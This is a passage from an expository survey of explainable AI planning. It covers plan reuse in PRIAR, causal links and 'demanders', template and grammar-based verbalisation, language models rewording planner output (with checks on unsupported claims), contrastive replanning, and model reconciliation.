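PRIAR's response to a failing validation depends on the type of condition. It can add a task to make an ordinary precondition true again, but some conditions can't be changed by any action. In one run, the old plan stacked a block where the new problem had a pyramid. No action can turn a pyramid into a block, so PRIAR discarded the stacking steps and used the planner to find another way to get the pyramid into place. SPA, a later system presented in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, also reuses plans but relies on plain causal links and ordering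 constraints instead of condition types.

Over about 80 sets of trials with toy blocks, PRIAR needed on average 79 percent less time when it reused a plan than when it planned from scratch. One problem with twelve blocks took 1,759 seconds from scratch, 77 seconds when PRIAR started from a plan for three blocks, and 21 seconds when it started from a plan for ten.

Baier and colleagues trace much of the later work on explaining plans to this early interest in adapting them. The link makes sense because deciding what to keep in an old plan requires knowing what each part is for. Kambhampati's *A Theory of Plan Modification* (1990) had already called the structure an "explanation of correctness", although only the planner used it. PRIAR's planner records the validations as it works, but a program can also compute them afterwards in polynomial time, at least for simple actions like those in the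 painting problem.

The rebuilt links, like the recorded ones, cannot explain why PaintCeiling comes before PaintLadder. In a footnote, Kambhampati and Hendler mention a solution, in which a program attaches to each ordering the validations that would break without it. If PaintLadder could come before PaintCeiling, the validation for ladder-dry would break. This recovers the threat in entry 4 of the painting log without using the log. An ordering that protects no validation is there only because the planner had to produce a sequence.

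Validations also identify, at any point while the plan is being carried out, the facts that must stay true for the rest of it to work. These are the facts whose validations began before that point and end after it. When the painter is about to start on the ceiling, they are has-paint and ladder-dry. Once the ceiling is done, they are has-paint and ceiling-painted, so splashing the ladder no longer affects the plan.

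The structure contains no information about alternatives. PRIAR keeps the finished plan and how its tasks were broken down, but not the rest of the search, and Kambhampati and Hendler note that validations contain nothing about which plans are preferable. In their example, a plan for taking a flight and reading a newspaper includes buying the newspaper at the airport. If the flight is no longer a goal, PRIAR still keeps the trip to the airport, because the plan relies on it to get the newspaper. Every step of the new plan has a validation, even though going to the airport is a poor way to get a newspaper.

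### Where causal links mislead

Suppose a link carries the fact *e* from action A to action B. The usual explanation is that the robot does A to achieve *e*, which enables B. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, call this the standard approach. Justin uses it, as does PlanVerb, a program that describes plans in English. Lindner and Olz found four situations in which it goes wrong.

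In the main example, a robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure that there is coke in the fridge. The fridge holds only one, so the action RefillFridge requires it to be empty. The plan is ServeCoke, then RefillFridge. ServeCoke empties the fridge, so there is a causal link between the two actions, and the standard explanation is that the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge so that it can refill it. The link is correct, but the explanation wrongly treats every useful effect as an intended one, and emptying the fridge only creates more work.

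A rule that prefers links leading straight to a goal avoids this only when the action has such a link. ServeCoke has one when the goal is to have served the coke. But Lindner and Olz point out that if the goal is instead for the robot to be paid, and it must serve the coke before it can collect the money, both links from ServeCoke lead to other actions and the rule cannot choose between them. More neutral wording also helps only partly. "Serving the coke results in an empty fridge, which enables refilling it" is true, but a robot that always talked like this would never give a purpose for its actions.

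Another problem arises when two actions produce the same fact. A person orders coffee with a glass of water, and the robot's goals are to have served coffee, water and something to drink. Both ServeCoffee and ServeWater achieve the third goal. Most people would say that the coffee is the drink and the water comes with it, but the task model doesn't encode this distinction. The backward procedure would attribute the third goal to whichever action came last, and the robot can serve the coffee and water in either order.

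Sometimes a plan has no causal link where a person would expect one. Suppose a robot passes close to somebody on the way to its destination, which counts as a violation of social norms, and then says sorry. One of its goals is to leave no violation without an apology. A person would say the robot apologized because it passed too close, but no causal link can connect the two actions. The SaySorry action has no preconditions, since a robot can apologize even when it has done nothing wrong. The links show only that the apology achieves the robot's goal, not why there was a violation to apologize for.

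Finally, the two ends of a chain of links can't always be linked directly. We can say that someone turns on the coffee machine to have coffee, without mentioning the button in between. But skipping the middle step in the fridge example gives the absurd explanation that serving the coke achieves having coke in the fridge. This matters for long plans, because skipping the middle of a chain is one of the easiest ways to shorten an explanation.

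### Facts that make an action necessary

Lindner and Olz propose separating facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary, which they call "demanders". A fact *e* that is true just before an action is a demander of that action if, had *e* been false at that moment, some selection of the later actions (possibly empty), in their original order, would have reached the goal without that action.

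The test works on both robots. The fridge is empty just before RefillFridge. If it had contained a coke, the goals would already have been met, so the empty fridge is a demander of RefillFridge. Likewise, if there had been no violation just before SaySorry, the robot could have stopped there, so the violation is a demander of SaySorry, even though it is not a precondition of that action.

A precondition that is not a demander is a "proper enabler". The program then replaces causal links with two types of link. A demander link from A to B means that A produced a fact *e* that makes B necessary, which the program words as "results in *e*, which requires B". An enabler link means that A produced a fact that only makes B possible, which the program words as "which enables B". The robot can now explain that serving the coke results in an empty fridge, which requires refilling the fridge.

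Here are the links that the definitions give for the painting plan:

| From | Fact | To | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | has-paint is false | GetPaint | requires it |
| Start | ceiling-painted is false | PaintCeiling | requires it |
| Start | ladder-painted is false | PaintLadder | requires it |
| GetPaint | has-paint is true | PaintCeiling | enables it |
| GetPaint | has-paint is true | PaintLadder | enables it |
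| Start | ladder-dry is true | PaintCeiling | enables it |
| PaintCeiling | ceiling-painted is true | Finish | fulfills a goal |
| PaintLadder | ladder-painted is true | Finish | fulfills a goal |

There is still no link between PaintCeiling and PaintLadder, so explaining their order still requires the separate check for threats.

The role of a fact can depend on how the goal is worded. Suppose a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway. If the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, the fact that it is in the office merely enables the move. If the goal is to get the chair out of the office, that same fact requires the move. This matches how people would describe the two errands.

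Lindner and Olz tried the method on a real robot, which asked a person to open the door of a lab, drove in and asked for the door to be shut to keep noise out of the office. Working out all the links and sentences took 120 milliseconds. The example also shows a weakness of the test, which changes only one fact at a time. The task model has separate facts for the door being open and the office being protected from noise. Changing only the first fact, so that the door is shut, leaves the office unprotected. The open door therefore does not count as a reason for asking someone to close it, and the robot can mention only the noise.

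Deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, and the program may have to try every selection of the later actions. For the first action in a plan of 26, there are over 33 million selections. Lindner and Olz consider this acceptable for short plans. Where the four problems don't arise, they recommend ordinary causal links, which are quick to compute.

The test also assumes that the plan contains no redundant actions. If the plan includes two trips for paint, it would work without the first trip whatever was in the shed, so the absence of the old tin would pass the test as a fact that demands the first trip. Any other fact that the plan doesn't depend on would also pass, such as whether it is raining, but "The tin is not in the shed, which requires getting paint" sounds convincing. Removing redundant actions first is therefore more important here than it is for causal links.

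Two of the four problems remain. The new links do not show when it is safe to skip the middle of a chain, and they give no basis for choosing between the coffee and the water. If the person already had something to drink, the robot would still have to bring both, so the lack of a drink is not a demander of either action. Lindner and Olz think solving this requires world knowledge, such as that people serve water with coffee and not the other way round. They did not test whether people prefer the new explanations.

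### What a record of the apology plan would contain

A record of flaws and repairs might seem to avoid these problems, since it shows which flaw each repair was meant to fix. Lindner and Olz do not make this comparison, so what follows is analysis, not a published finding.

Let the robot's goals be at-goal and no-violation, where no-violation is true at the start. ClosePassby makes at-goal true and no-violation false, and SaySorry makes no-violation true. Neither has preconditions. A plan-space planner that tries to reuse existing facts before adding actions would produce this log:

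| Entry | Flaw and type | Repairs available | Repair chosen | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at-goal (open condition) | add ClosePassby | add ClosePassby | no |
| 2 | no-violation (open condition) | link from Start; add SaySorry | link from Start | yes |
| 3 | ClosePassby would undo no-violation (threat) | none | none | yes |
| 4 | no-violation (open condition) | add SaySorry | add SaySorry | no |
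| 5 | ClosePassby could undo no-violation after the apology (threat) | order ClosePassby before SaySorry | order ClosePassby before SaySorry | no |

Pruning the dead branch leaves entries 1, 4 and 5. Entry 5 shows that the apology comes second because passing close to somebody after apologizing would cause a new violation. But pruning removes the explanation that Lindner and Olz wanted, which is why the robot has to apologize at all when there was no violation to begin with. That reason is in entries 2 and 3, where the planner relied on there being no violation in the initial state and found that ClosePassby would cause one.

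Suppose the planner had tried SaySorry first at entry 2. It would have ordered the two actions and finished without backtracking. The plan would be the same, but the log would contain no failed attempt to plan without an apology. It would list the link from Start as an available repair, without showing that this repair could not have worked.

What the log contains depends on the planner's heuristic. VHPOP's heuristic, which ignores threats, scores relying on the initial state at 3 and adding SaySorry at 4. The planner would therefore try the initial state first, and the reason for the apology would end up in the log. In the painting problem, the same heuristic avoided the dead branch, which kept OpenOldTin out of the log. A heuristic that took threats into account would avoid the dead branch here too and keep the reason for the apology out of the log, so a better planner could leave a less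 informative record.

In the coke plan, the logged reason for serving the coke depends on which goal the planner handles first. If it starts with the goal of serving the coke, it adds ServeCoke for that purpose, and the log correctly shows the empty fridge as something RefillFridge used later. If it starts with the goal of having coke in the fridge and chooses RefillFridge, it then needs an empty fridge. Only ServeCoke can empty the fridge, so the planner adds it for that reason and later finds that it also achieves the other goal. The log then records emptying the fridge as the original reason for serving the coke, which is the explanation Lindner and Olz objected to.

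A program can find the missing reason in both examples without a log or the computationally demanding counterfactual test. For each causal link in the finished plan, it checks whether the fact the link supplies was true earlier and, if so, which actions have since made it false. SaySorry restores no-violation, which was true from the start until ClosePassby made it false. RefillFridge replaces the coke that ServeCoke removed from the fridge. This check takes one pass through the plan for each link, and the answer does not depend on how the planner searched.

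However, the shortcut is weaker than the demander test. Suppose RefillFridge also stocked the fridge with milk, and the robot had to provide milk as well. The shortcut would still give the missing coke as the reason for the refill. The demander test would not, because the robot would have to go and get the milk even if there were a coke in the fridge.

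## Putting the explanation into words

Each reason for a plan, whether it comes from a log or from causal links rebuilt afterwards, consists of an action, a fact, and the step that needs the fact. This data takes so few forms that a program can turn it into English with templates, which are sentences with gaps to fill in.

### Templates for the painting plan

Somebody first has to write a phrase for each name in the task model. PaintCeiling becomes "painting the ceiling", GetPaint becomes "a trip for paint" and Finish becomes "the goal". A fact needs two phrases, one for when it is true and one for when it is false, such as "a dry ladder" and "a wet ladder". Four templates then cover every surviving entry in the painting log, where [step] is whatever the log lists under "needed by":

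| Repair | Template |
|---|---|
| Add an action | [Step] requires [fact], so the plan includes [action]. |
| Reuse an existing action | [Step] requires [fact], and the plan already includes [action]. |
| Use a fact that is already true | [Step] requires [fact], which is there from the start. |
| Order two actions to remove a threat | [Step] comes before [threat], because [threat] leaves [opposite of fact]. |

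Filling them in, with the goals first, gives the full explanation:

1. The goal requires a painted ceiling, so the plan includes painting the ceiling. (Entry 1)
2. The goal requires a painted ladder, so the plan includes painting the ladder. (Entry 2)
3. Painting the ceiling requires paint, so the plan includes a trip for paint. (Entry 7)
4. Painting the ladder requires paint, and the plan already includes a trip for paint. (Entry 8)
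5. Painting the ceiling requires a dry ladder, which is there from the start. (Entry 3)
6. Painting the ceiling comes before painting the ladder, because painting the ladder leaves a wet ladder. (Entry 4)

Anyone who doubts a sentence can look up its entry. But this is 82 words for three actions, and nobody would talk like this. Merging entries 7 and 8, merging entries 3 and 4, and leaving out the goals, which the reader presumably knows, gives a version with 25 words:

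> Get paint for the ceiling and the ladder. Paint the ceiling first, because this requires a dry ladder and painting the ladder makes it wet.

The short version keeps both uses of the paint and the reason for the order. Shortening it further to "get paint, paint the ceiling, then paint the ladder" would list the steps without explaining them.

The template for threats needs a second form for when the planner puts the threatening action before the action that supplies the fact. For the robot that has to apologize, this could be "The robot passes close by before it apologizes, because passing close by afterward would leave a violation."

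Templates cannot improve a poor reason. If the log records that the planner added ServeCoke to empty the fridge, the program will write "Refilling the fridge requires an empty fridge, so the plan includes serving the coke." This sentence is grammatical and matches the log, but it gives the explanation that Lindner and Olz objected to.

### Grammar tags and levels of detail

Fixed phrases are less convenient when actions have parameters, because the sentence has to change with the robot, the rooms and the tense. In *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022), whoever writes the task model instead tags each action with its grammar. The tags for moving a robot, for example, list "go", "travel" and "move" as possible verbs, make the robot the subject, and add phrases for where it comes from and where it is going. The program picks among the alternatives at random. An exclamation mark after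 a phrase means the program must never drop it, and in this example only the destination has one. Separate software conjugates the verbs, so the same tags can describe an action before, during or after its execution.

PlanVerb shortens a plan by compressing consecutive uses of the same action, which it does in two situations:

- If only one parameter differs, it joins the values in a list. Grasping A, then B, then C becomes grasping A, B and C.
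- If one action ends where the next begins, it skips the point in between. Going from A to B, B to C and C to D becomes going from A to D, with B and C as optional details.

PlanVerb first separates the plan by who is acting, because otherwise one robot's actions would interrupt another's and prevent them from being compressed. As described, the method compares only action names and parameters, so it could hide an order that matters. If the painting problem had a single action, Paint, with the surface as its parameter, PlanVerb would merge the last two steps into "paint the ceiling and the ladder".

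Four settings control the detail. One limits the description to part of the plan or to a particular object. Another chooses between every action, a compressed summary, and only the actions that achieve goals. The abstraction setting has four levels, from exact coordinates and durations (A1) down to the few words that the grammar or an exclamation mark requires (A4). The explanation setting has five:

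| Level | Reasons included |
|---|---|
| E1 | none |
| E2 | links to an action that follows immediately |
| E3 | also some links to later actions |
| E4 | also the goals that actions achieve |
| E5 | every causal link |

At levels below E5, PlanVerb leaves out some reasons to avoid cluttered sentences. If it has already presented an action as the means to the next one, it omits the action's later uses. At E4, the painting plan would read roughly: "I will get paint so I can paint the ceiling to achieve the goal of the ceiling being painted. I will paint the ladder to achieve the goal of the ladder being painted." This omits the paint's second use, on the ladder, which E5 would include. No level would explain why the ceiling comes first, because PlanVerb takes its reasons only from causal links.

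The program also chooses its connecting phrases at random. In the published examples, it expresses a link to a later action once as "which will allow" and once as "so Tomo can" (Tomo is a robot). Only the second phrase suggests a purpose, as the misleading explanation of the coke did.

Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of a plan for a pair of office robots and asked them why the plan included certain actions. One description listed every action without reasons, and the other summarized the plan and gave reasons. More than 80 percent of participants answered correctly with the summary, compared with about half with the list. The share who said they didn't know was at most 2.4 percent with the summary and between 20 and 40 percent with the list, depending on the question. Participants rated the grammar of both at about 4.2 out of 5.

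The result is good evidence that people can read the generated sentences and find reasons in them, but weaker evidence that the explanations are good, because answering the questions required information that only one description contained. That description was also the compressed one, so the survey cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of summarizing. Participants' comments also suggested that explanations need reasons beyond causal links.

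### Narrating failures and changes of plan

A description written before execution goes out of date when something breaks. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrator for an underwater vehicle that maps structures, inspects rocks and turns valves. The narrator has templates for the start, completion and cancellation of an action. When something fails, a monitoring program reports the type of failure, the level of risk to the mission and any further details, and the narrator puts these into a sentence.

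In one example, the vehicle has reached a valve and started turning it when the monitor detects a water leak. The narrator reports that the vehicle is manipulating the valve, that this action has been cancelled, and that there is a water leak with a high level of risk. Meanwhile, the monitor removes the fact "the hardware is stable" from the planner's description of the current state. Since turning the valve requires stable hardware, the planner makes a new plan in which the vehicle is repaired before returning to its unfinished goals. The narrator then describes the new actions as they happen.

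The operator learns why the old plan stopped, but no sentence connects the repair to the valve. The new plan contains that causal link, and the first painting template would express it as "Turning the valve requires stable hardware, so the plan includes a repair." The narration leaves out how the low-level software detects failures, to avoid overloading the operator. Gavriilidis and colleagues did not test whether operators understood the narration, and say it needs further evaluation.

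### Language models as writers

Templates become tedious when there is a lot to report. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) collected 18 runs of a task in which a robot and a person inspected 12 computer drives. A logic program compared every pair of runs by cost, duration and number of tasks, and wrote out the results. At the highest level of detail, these comparisons averaged 1,789 words, which would take about 12 minutes to read aloud.

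The researchers gave each comparison to gpt-oss:20b, a small language model that anyone can download, and asked it to shorten and simplify the text without changing the meaning. The new versions averaged 132 words. Over the 153 pairs, they were 33, 86 and 93 percent shorter than the originals at the three levels of detail. In the published example, the model turns a page of phrases like "'Plan X cost' has value '0'" into a few sentences stating that Plan X has a lower cost than Plan Y and is faster and shorter, with the figures for each.

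Here the language model receives the reasons and changes only the wording. Asking it to supply reasons from the plan alone is a different task, though the results may look alike. If a language model is shown the plan GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder and asked why the ceiling comes before the ladder, it might well say that painters work from the top down so that drips don't spoil fresh paint. This is sensible advice, but the task model contains nothing about drips. A reader who believed it might paint the ladder first, cover it with a sheet to keep off drips, and then have no dry ladder to stand on while painting the ceiling.

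*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which GPT-4o gave a false explanation of a university degree plan made by the paper's planning system. The question was why the plan did not put a programming course in semester 3, which would have been just as good. GPT-4o had the plan and the problem data but no analysis of the question, and it replied that the change would violate the prerequisites of later courses. It had accepted the question's assumption that there was a reason to avoid semester 3, and made one up.

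GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and a stronger language model, given the full task model, might infer that semester 3 was fine or that painting the ladder makes it wet. But it would then be doing the work of the planner or the explainer, and somebody would have to check its reasoning, whereas with a record the reasoning is already done.

It is easy to let a language model add content by accident when it is only meant to reword an explanation. *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots* (2024) describes a teaching tool in which GPT-3.5 rewords error messages for novices. According to the paper, the model "merely acts as a translation interface", but the prompt also asks it to suggest how to fix the problem, which adds new content. Some systems deliberately give language models a larger role. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), for example, they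 mediate a conversation about conflicting goals.

### Tying each sentence to the record

*Why Not?* (2026), a paper on scheduling missions, has a clear rule for any program that presents a solver's evidence: it may rephrase or reorder the evidence but must not add claims. A prompt can include this rule but cannot enforce it. For the painting log, an explainer could enforce much of it as follows:

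1. Give the language model only the surviving log entries, with their numbers, and tell it to use nothing else.
2. Require it to cite the relevant entry numbers after every sentence.
3. Have an ordinary program reject any sentence that cites no entry or a nonexistent one, and check that the text cites every entry it is supposed to cover.
4. If the draft fails, ask for another, and after a few failures use the templates instead.

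Here is how this would work on an imaginary draft:

| Sentence | Entries cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get paint for both jobs. | 7, 8 | accepted |
| Paint the ceiling first, because painting the ladder makes it wet. | 3, 4 | accepted |
| Working from the top down also avoids drips. | none | rejected |
| Use the leftover paint on the ladder. | 8 | accepted, wrongly |

The last sentence cites the right entry, but the entry contains nothing about leftovers. A citation shows where a claim is supposed to come from but doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct. A stricter program would convert each sentence back into an action, a fact and the step that needs that fact, and compare these with the entry. It would probably need another language model to convert free text reliably, and that model can also make mistakes.

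Checking for missing entries matters as much as checking for invented ones. When a user of the degree planner asks for an impossible change, the system finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints and uses templates to turn each one into a sentence. GPT-4o then writes the explanation. Because the set is minimal, an explanation that omits any of these constraints no longer shows that the change is impossible.

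Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sentences either as a plain list or as a graph that links constraints involving the same decisions. The graph raised the average share of reasons included in its explanations from 64 to 84 percent for degree plans and from 69 to 85 percent for project schedules, but it made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. For the painting log, the equivalent would be to include the pointers from each repair to whatever created the flaw. Even with the graph, the model left out about one reason in six, and a check on citations could catch these omissions.

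Some sentences may not need a language model. In *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), DeepSeek R1 put individual proof steps from a logic puzzle into words, and two annotators rated 275 of them. The model's wording was often imprecise for short, trivial steps. Those are the steps that templates handle best, so an explainer could use the language model only for merging and shortening text.

### How well the words match the evidence

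Researchers now study how well language models explain plans. The 2026 program of HAXP, an ICAPS workshop on explainable planning, includes a paper called *Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?* Evaluations of systems that put planner output into words have mostly used automatic measures, some of which would miss serious errors.

For the drive inspections, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning by counting the words the two texts shared. Similarity averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. But "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" contain the same words, so a rewrite that reversed every comparison could score just as well. The researchers also read the results and found one 941-word explanation that was harder to read than the original.

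Other systems explain Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible futures and recording the outcomes in a tree. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates a question about transport bookings into logic, uses the logical form to extract evidence from the tree, and has a language model word the answer. In an automatic test of factual consistency on 620 questions, Llama 3.1 scored 25.8 percent by itself and 67.9 percent with the extracted evidence.

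*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic and lets the language model interpret the recorded tree directly. In a small game about crossing a frozen lake, 15 of 21 answers mentioned everything the researchers checked for, such as the chosen action and its risk. However, an answer can mention a risk and still get it wrong. The paper's sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 percent in one paragraph and 78.4 percent in the next.

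*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these systems, an assistant for planning a lunar rover's route. It can look up documents, read the planner's output and run the planner again under new conditions. Its prompt requires every factual claim to come from one of these tools or from the user's question. When GPT-5.4 wrote the responses, 90.9 percent of the claims had support, compared with 26.7 percent for the same model without tools. The comparison favors the assistant, because the model without tools was given only the question and had no access to the plan. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels 87.8 percent of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

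About one claim in eleven therefore lacked support despite the rule in the prompt. When Opus 4.8 wrote the answer to a question about spare time, it added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours, a figure none of the tools had produced. Errors like this are fairly easy to catch because a program can compare each number in the answer with the supplied data. The same check would have caught the contradictory risks on the frozen lake.

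Wrong reasons are harder to catch. The rover assistant was consistent when it looked up a fact or ran the planner, but it gave inconsistent answers to questions such as why the path turned at a certain point. When asked in different ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. Ho and colleagues found that the unsupported answers concerned planner behavior that the retrieved documents did not explain, which left the model to supply its own reasons.

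## Answering a user who expected a different plan

People who question a plan often have an alternative in mind. They ask a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?", and a justification of "this" alone does not answer it. A record of flaws and repairs covers an alternative only if the planner happened to consider it, as it did with the old tin, and causal links rebuilt from a finished plan cover no alternatives.

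A program can respond in two main ways. It can plan again with the user's suggestion built in to see where that leads, or it can look for the mistaken belief that made the user expect a different plan and correct it.

### What people ask about a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, began by collecting questions. They showed animations of three plans to 15 people from outside planning research. In one, a family crossed a river by boat. In another, trucks and planes delivered six packages, and in the last a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The table shows what they asked and how the program changes the planning problem in response:

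| Question | Times asked | Change to the planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | forbid the action |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | 35 | follow the plan up to that point, substitute the other action, and plan the rest again |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | require the action |
| Why do these two actions come in this order? | 10 | reverse the order |
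| Why is this action outside a certain period? | 6 | allow it only in that period |
| Why is this action not earlier or later? | 6 | require it at an earlier or later time |
| Why is this action not in a certain period? | 2 | require it in that period, and allow it at other times too |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | none |

The instructions for two of the animations asked for questions about decisions and actions in the plan, which encourages "why" questions. But the instructions for the first animation had no such restriction, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were still "why" questions.

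The claim that about 90 percent of the questions were contrastive depends on how the questions were classified. Krarup and colleagues interpret "Why is this action in the plan?" as "Why is it there, rather than not there?", which makes almost any question about an action contrastive. Some of the people who asked those 75 questions may only have wanted to know what the action was for, which a causal link would answer without any new planning.

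### Planning again with the user's suggestion

Suppose the painting problem has a fifth action, LetLadderDry, which has no preconditions and makes ladder-dry true. The planner still returns GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder, because it is the shortest plan. The user asks, "Why not paint the ladder first?"

At entry 3, the log would now list two possible repairs, a link from Start and a new LetLadderDry action. It would give the reason for choosing the link as "adds no new action". That justifies one repair, but it does not tell the user what the whole plan would look like if the ladder came first. Krarup and colleagues' method finds out:

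1. The program turns the question into a constraint, in this case that PaintLadder must come before PaintCeiling.
2. It compiles the constraint into the task model, which means expressing it with ordinary facts and actions. Here it can invent a fact called ladder-came-first, which is false at the start. PaintLadder makes the new fact true, and PaintCeiling requires it.
3. The original planner solves the changed problem.
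4. The program checks the new plan against the original task model and displays the two plans next to each other, with the differences highlighted.

| Step | Original plan | Plan with the ladder first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GetPaint | GetPaint |
| 2 | PaintCeiling | PaintLadder |
| 3 | PaintLadder | LetLadderDry |
| 4 | | PaintCeiling |

The user can paint the ladder first, but this takes four actions instead of three. They may decide the extra action is worth it, or they can keep the constraint and ask another question. Because the constraint is part of the task model, the user can go on adding constraints in the same way without modifying the planner. However, the comparison depends on how the planner measures plans. If it only counts actions, a night of drying counts the same as a trip for paint.

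Krarup and colleagues' main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, prepare shelves and move pallets. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom finishes preparing the shelves and then drives to another shelf for no obvious reason. If the user asks why, the program forbids the move and finds a plan that takes 23.5 minutes. Without the move, Tom is standing where Jerry needs to deliver a pallet, so Tom has to go back and fetch that pallet instead.

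Sometimes the new plan satisfies the constraint without testing the user's suggestion. When the user asks why Jerry delivers one pallet before the other, the program returns a plan in which Tom delivers one of them. This plan doesn't show what would happen if Jerry made both deliveries in the opposite order. To get that comparison, the user has to add a constraint that Jerry must make both.

Something similar happens if the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4. In the new plan, Tom makes a detour to prepare it, but neither robot then uses it. Krarup and colleagues describe a stricter compilation, which requires a chain of causal links from the suggested action to a goal. Under this rule, the plan takes 29 minutes, and Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. The plan is still not perfectly justified by Fink and Yang's standard, because one could remove the preparation,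 the putting down and the picking up together. Preparing shelf 4 may have no good use, but neither plan proves this.

### Slow answers and poor alternatives

A constraint can make planning harder by ruling out easy solutions, or easier by ruling out false starts. Krarup and colleagues measured this effect on 12 problems from planning competitions. They generated ten random questions of each of the seven contrastive types for every problem, 840 in total, and usually gave the planner three minutes per question.

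The median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds for every problem. These figures exclude the 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within the limit. The planner was most likely to fail when an action was forbidden, in 30 of 120 cases, perhaps because some of the forbidden actions were essential.

Users may ask several questions in a row, so Krarup and colleagues also took 30 problems and added up to 12 constraints to each, one at a time. With all 12 constraints added, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes. Its failures were usually caused by one especially difficult constraint rather than a gradual slowdown.

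A more serious objection is that the planner may answer with a poor plan. A planner that doesn't guarantee optimality might respond to the question about the ladder with GetPaint, PaintLadder, LetLadderDry, GetPaint, PaintCeiling. This plan is valid, but the second trip for paint is useless. The user would conclude that painting the ladder first requires two extra actions, when it requires only one. Removing redundant actions before the comparison would fix this example, but a plan can be poor even if it has no redundant actions.

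If the new plan is better than the original, the original was not optimal. A worse plan is less informative, because the user's suggestion may be bad or the planner may have missed a good way of following it. The planner can answer honestly by describing the new plan as the best one it found in the time allowed.

On the harder problems in the experiments, many of the random questions led to better plans than the original. One shortened a plan by about a third. Krarup and colleagues see this as an advantage, since users can improve plans by questioning them, and it is one for someone who has to approve a plan. But it also means that the original plan was not a reliable standard for judging the user's suggestion.

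Requiring optimal plans would solve the problem in principle, but when planning involves time and numerical quantities, no algorithm can always find an optimal plan, no matter how long it runs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same point about systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

### Did the comparison help?

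Krarup and colleagues tested the program with 20 volunteers, who imagined that they worked in the warehouse. Half used the full version. The other half also got a new plan for each question, but without the highlighted differences and costs. When rating statements that the explanations were satisfying, the first group typically chose "somewhat agree" and the second "neutral". The first group also asked more questions, 5.1 on average compared with 3.7.

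Both groups could ask for new plans, so the study measured the benefit of highlighting the differences between plans, not the benefit of replanning. Participants rated their satisfaction, but the study didn't test whether they understood the plan correctly. The difference in satisfaction between the groups was statistically significant, but the test appears to have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which would overstate the evidence from 20 people.

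The participants' comments may be more useful than the ratings. Several wanted the logic behind an action, or an argument for one choice over another, and one wanted the explanation as a sentence. Krarup and colleagues suggest using the causal structure of the two plans to produce such explanations. In the painting example, Start provides the dry ladder in the original plan, and LetLadderDry provides it in the new one. A template could express that difference as "If you paint the ladder first, you will have to let it dry before you paint the ceiling."

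### Correcting the user's picture of the task

When the program plans again to test a user's suggestion, it uses only the planner's own model of the task. If the user asks why the painter doesn't open the old tin, the program can require OpenOldTin, but then no plan exists. The user learns that the suggestion fails, but not that the shed is empty.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an explanation should start from the differences between what the user believes and what the planner's model contains. Model reconciliation means finding the smallest change to the user's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. The change can be to a fact in the initial state, a goal, or an action's cost, preconditions or effects.

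Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give a formal definition. Let *R* be the planner's model, *H* the program's estimate of the user's model, and π a plan that is optimal in *R*. An explanation is a set *E* of changes that bring *H* closer to *R*, such that

cost(π, *H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in *H* + *E*

Here *H* + *E* is the user's model after the changes. The smallest set that works is called a minimally complete explanation.

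In the original painting problem, without LetLadderDry, the planner's plan costs 7 if GetPaint costs 5 and every other action costs 1. A user who believes that the tin is in the shed expects the plan OpenOldTin, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder, which would cost 3. Telling them that the tin is not there is enough to explain the planner's choice, because every workable plan must then include GetPaint.

Now suppose that the user also thinks GetPaint costs 4. The program can test each set of corrections:

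| Corrections | Planner's plan costs | Cheapest plan costs | Does the user accept the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 3 | no |
| GetPaint costs 5 | 7 | 3 | no |
| the tin is not in the shed | 6 | 6 | yes |
| both | 7 | 7 | yes |

The minimal explanation mentions only the tin. A simpler method would correct every mistake about the actions in the plan, but this would correct the price of GetPaint and omit the tin, since OpenOldTin is not in the plan. Correcting every mistake in the user's model would work here, but could take pages for a realistic task.

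A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm automatically makes it crouch. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, and the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

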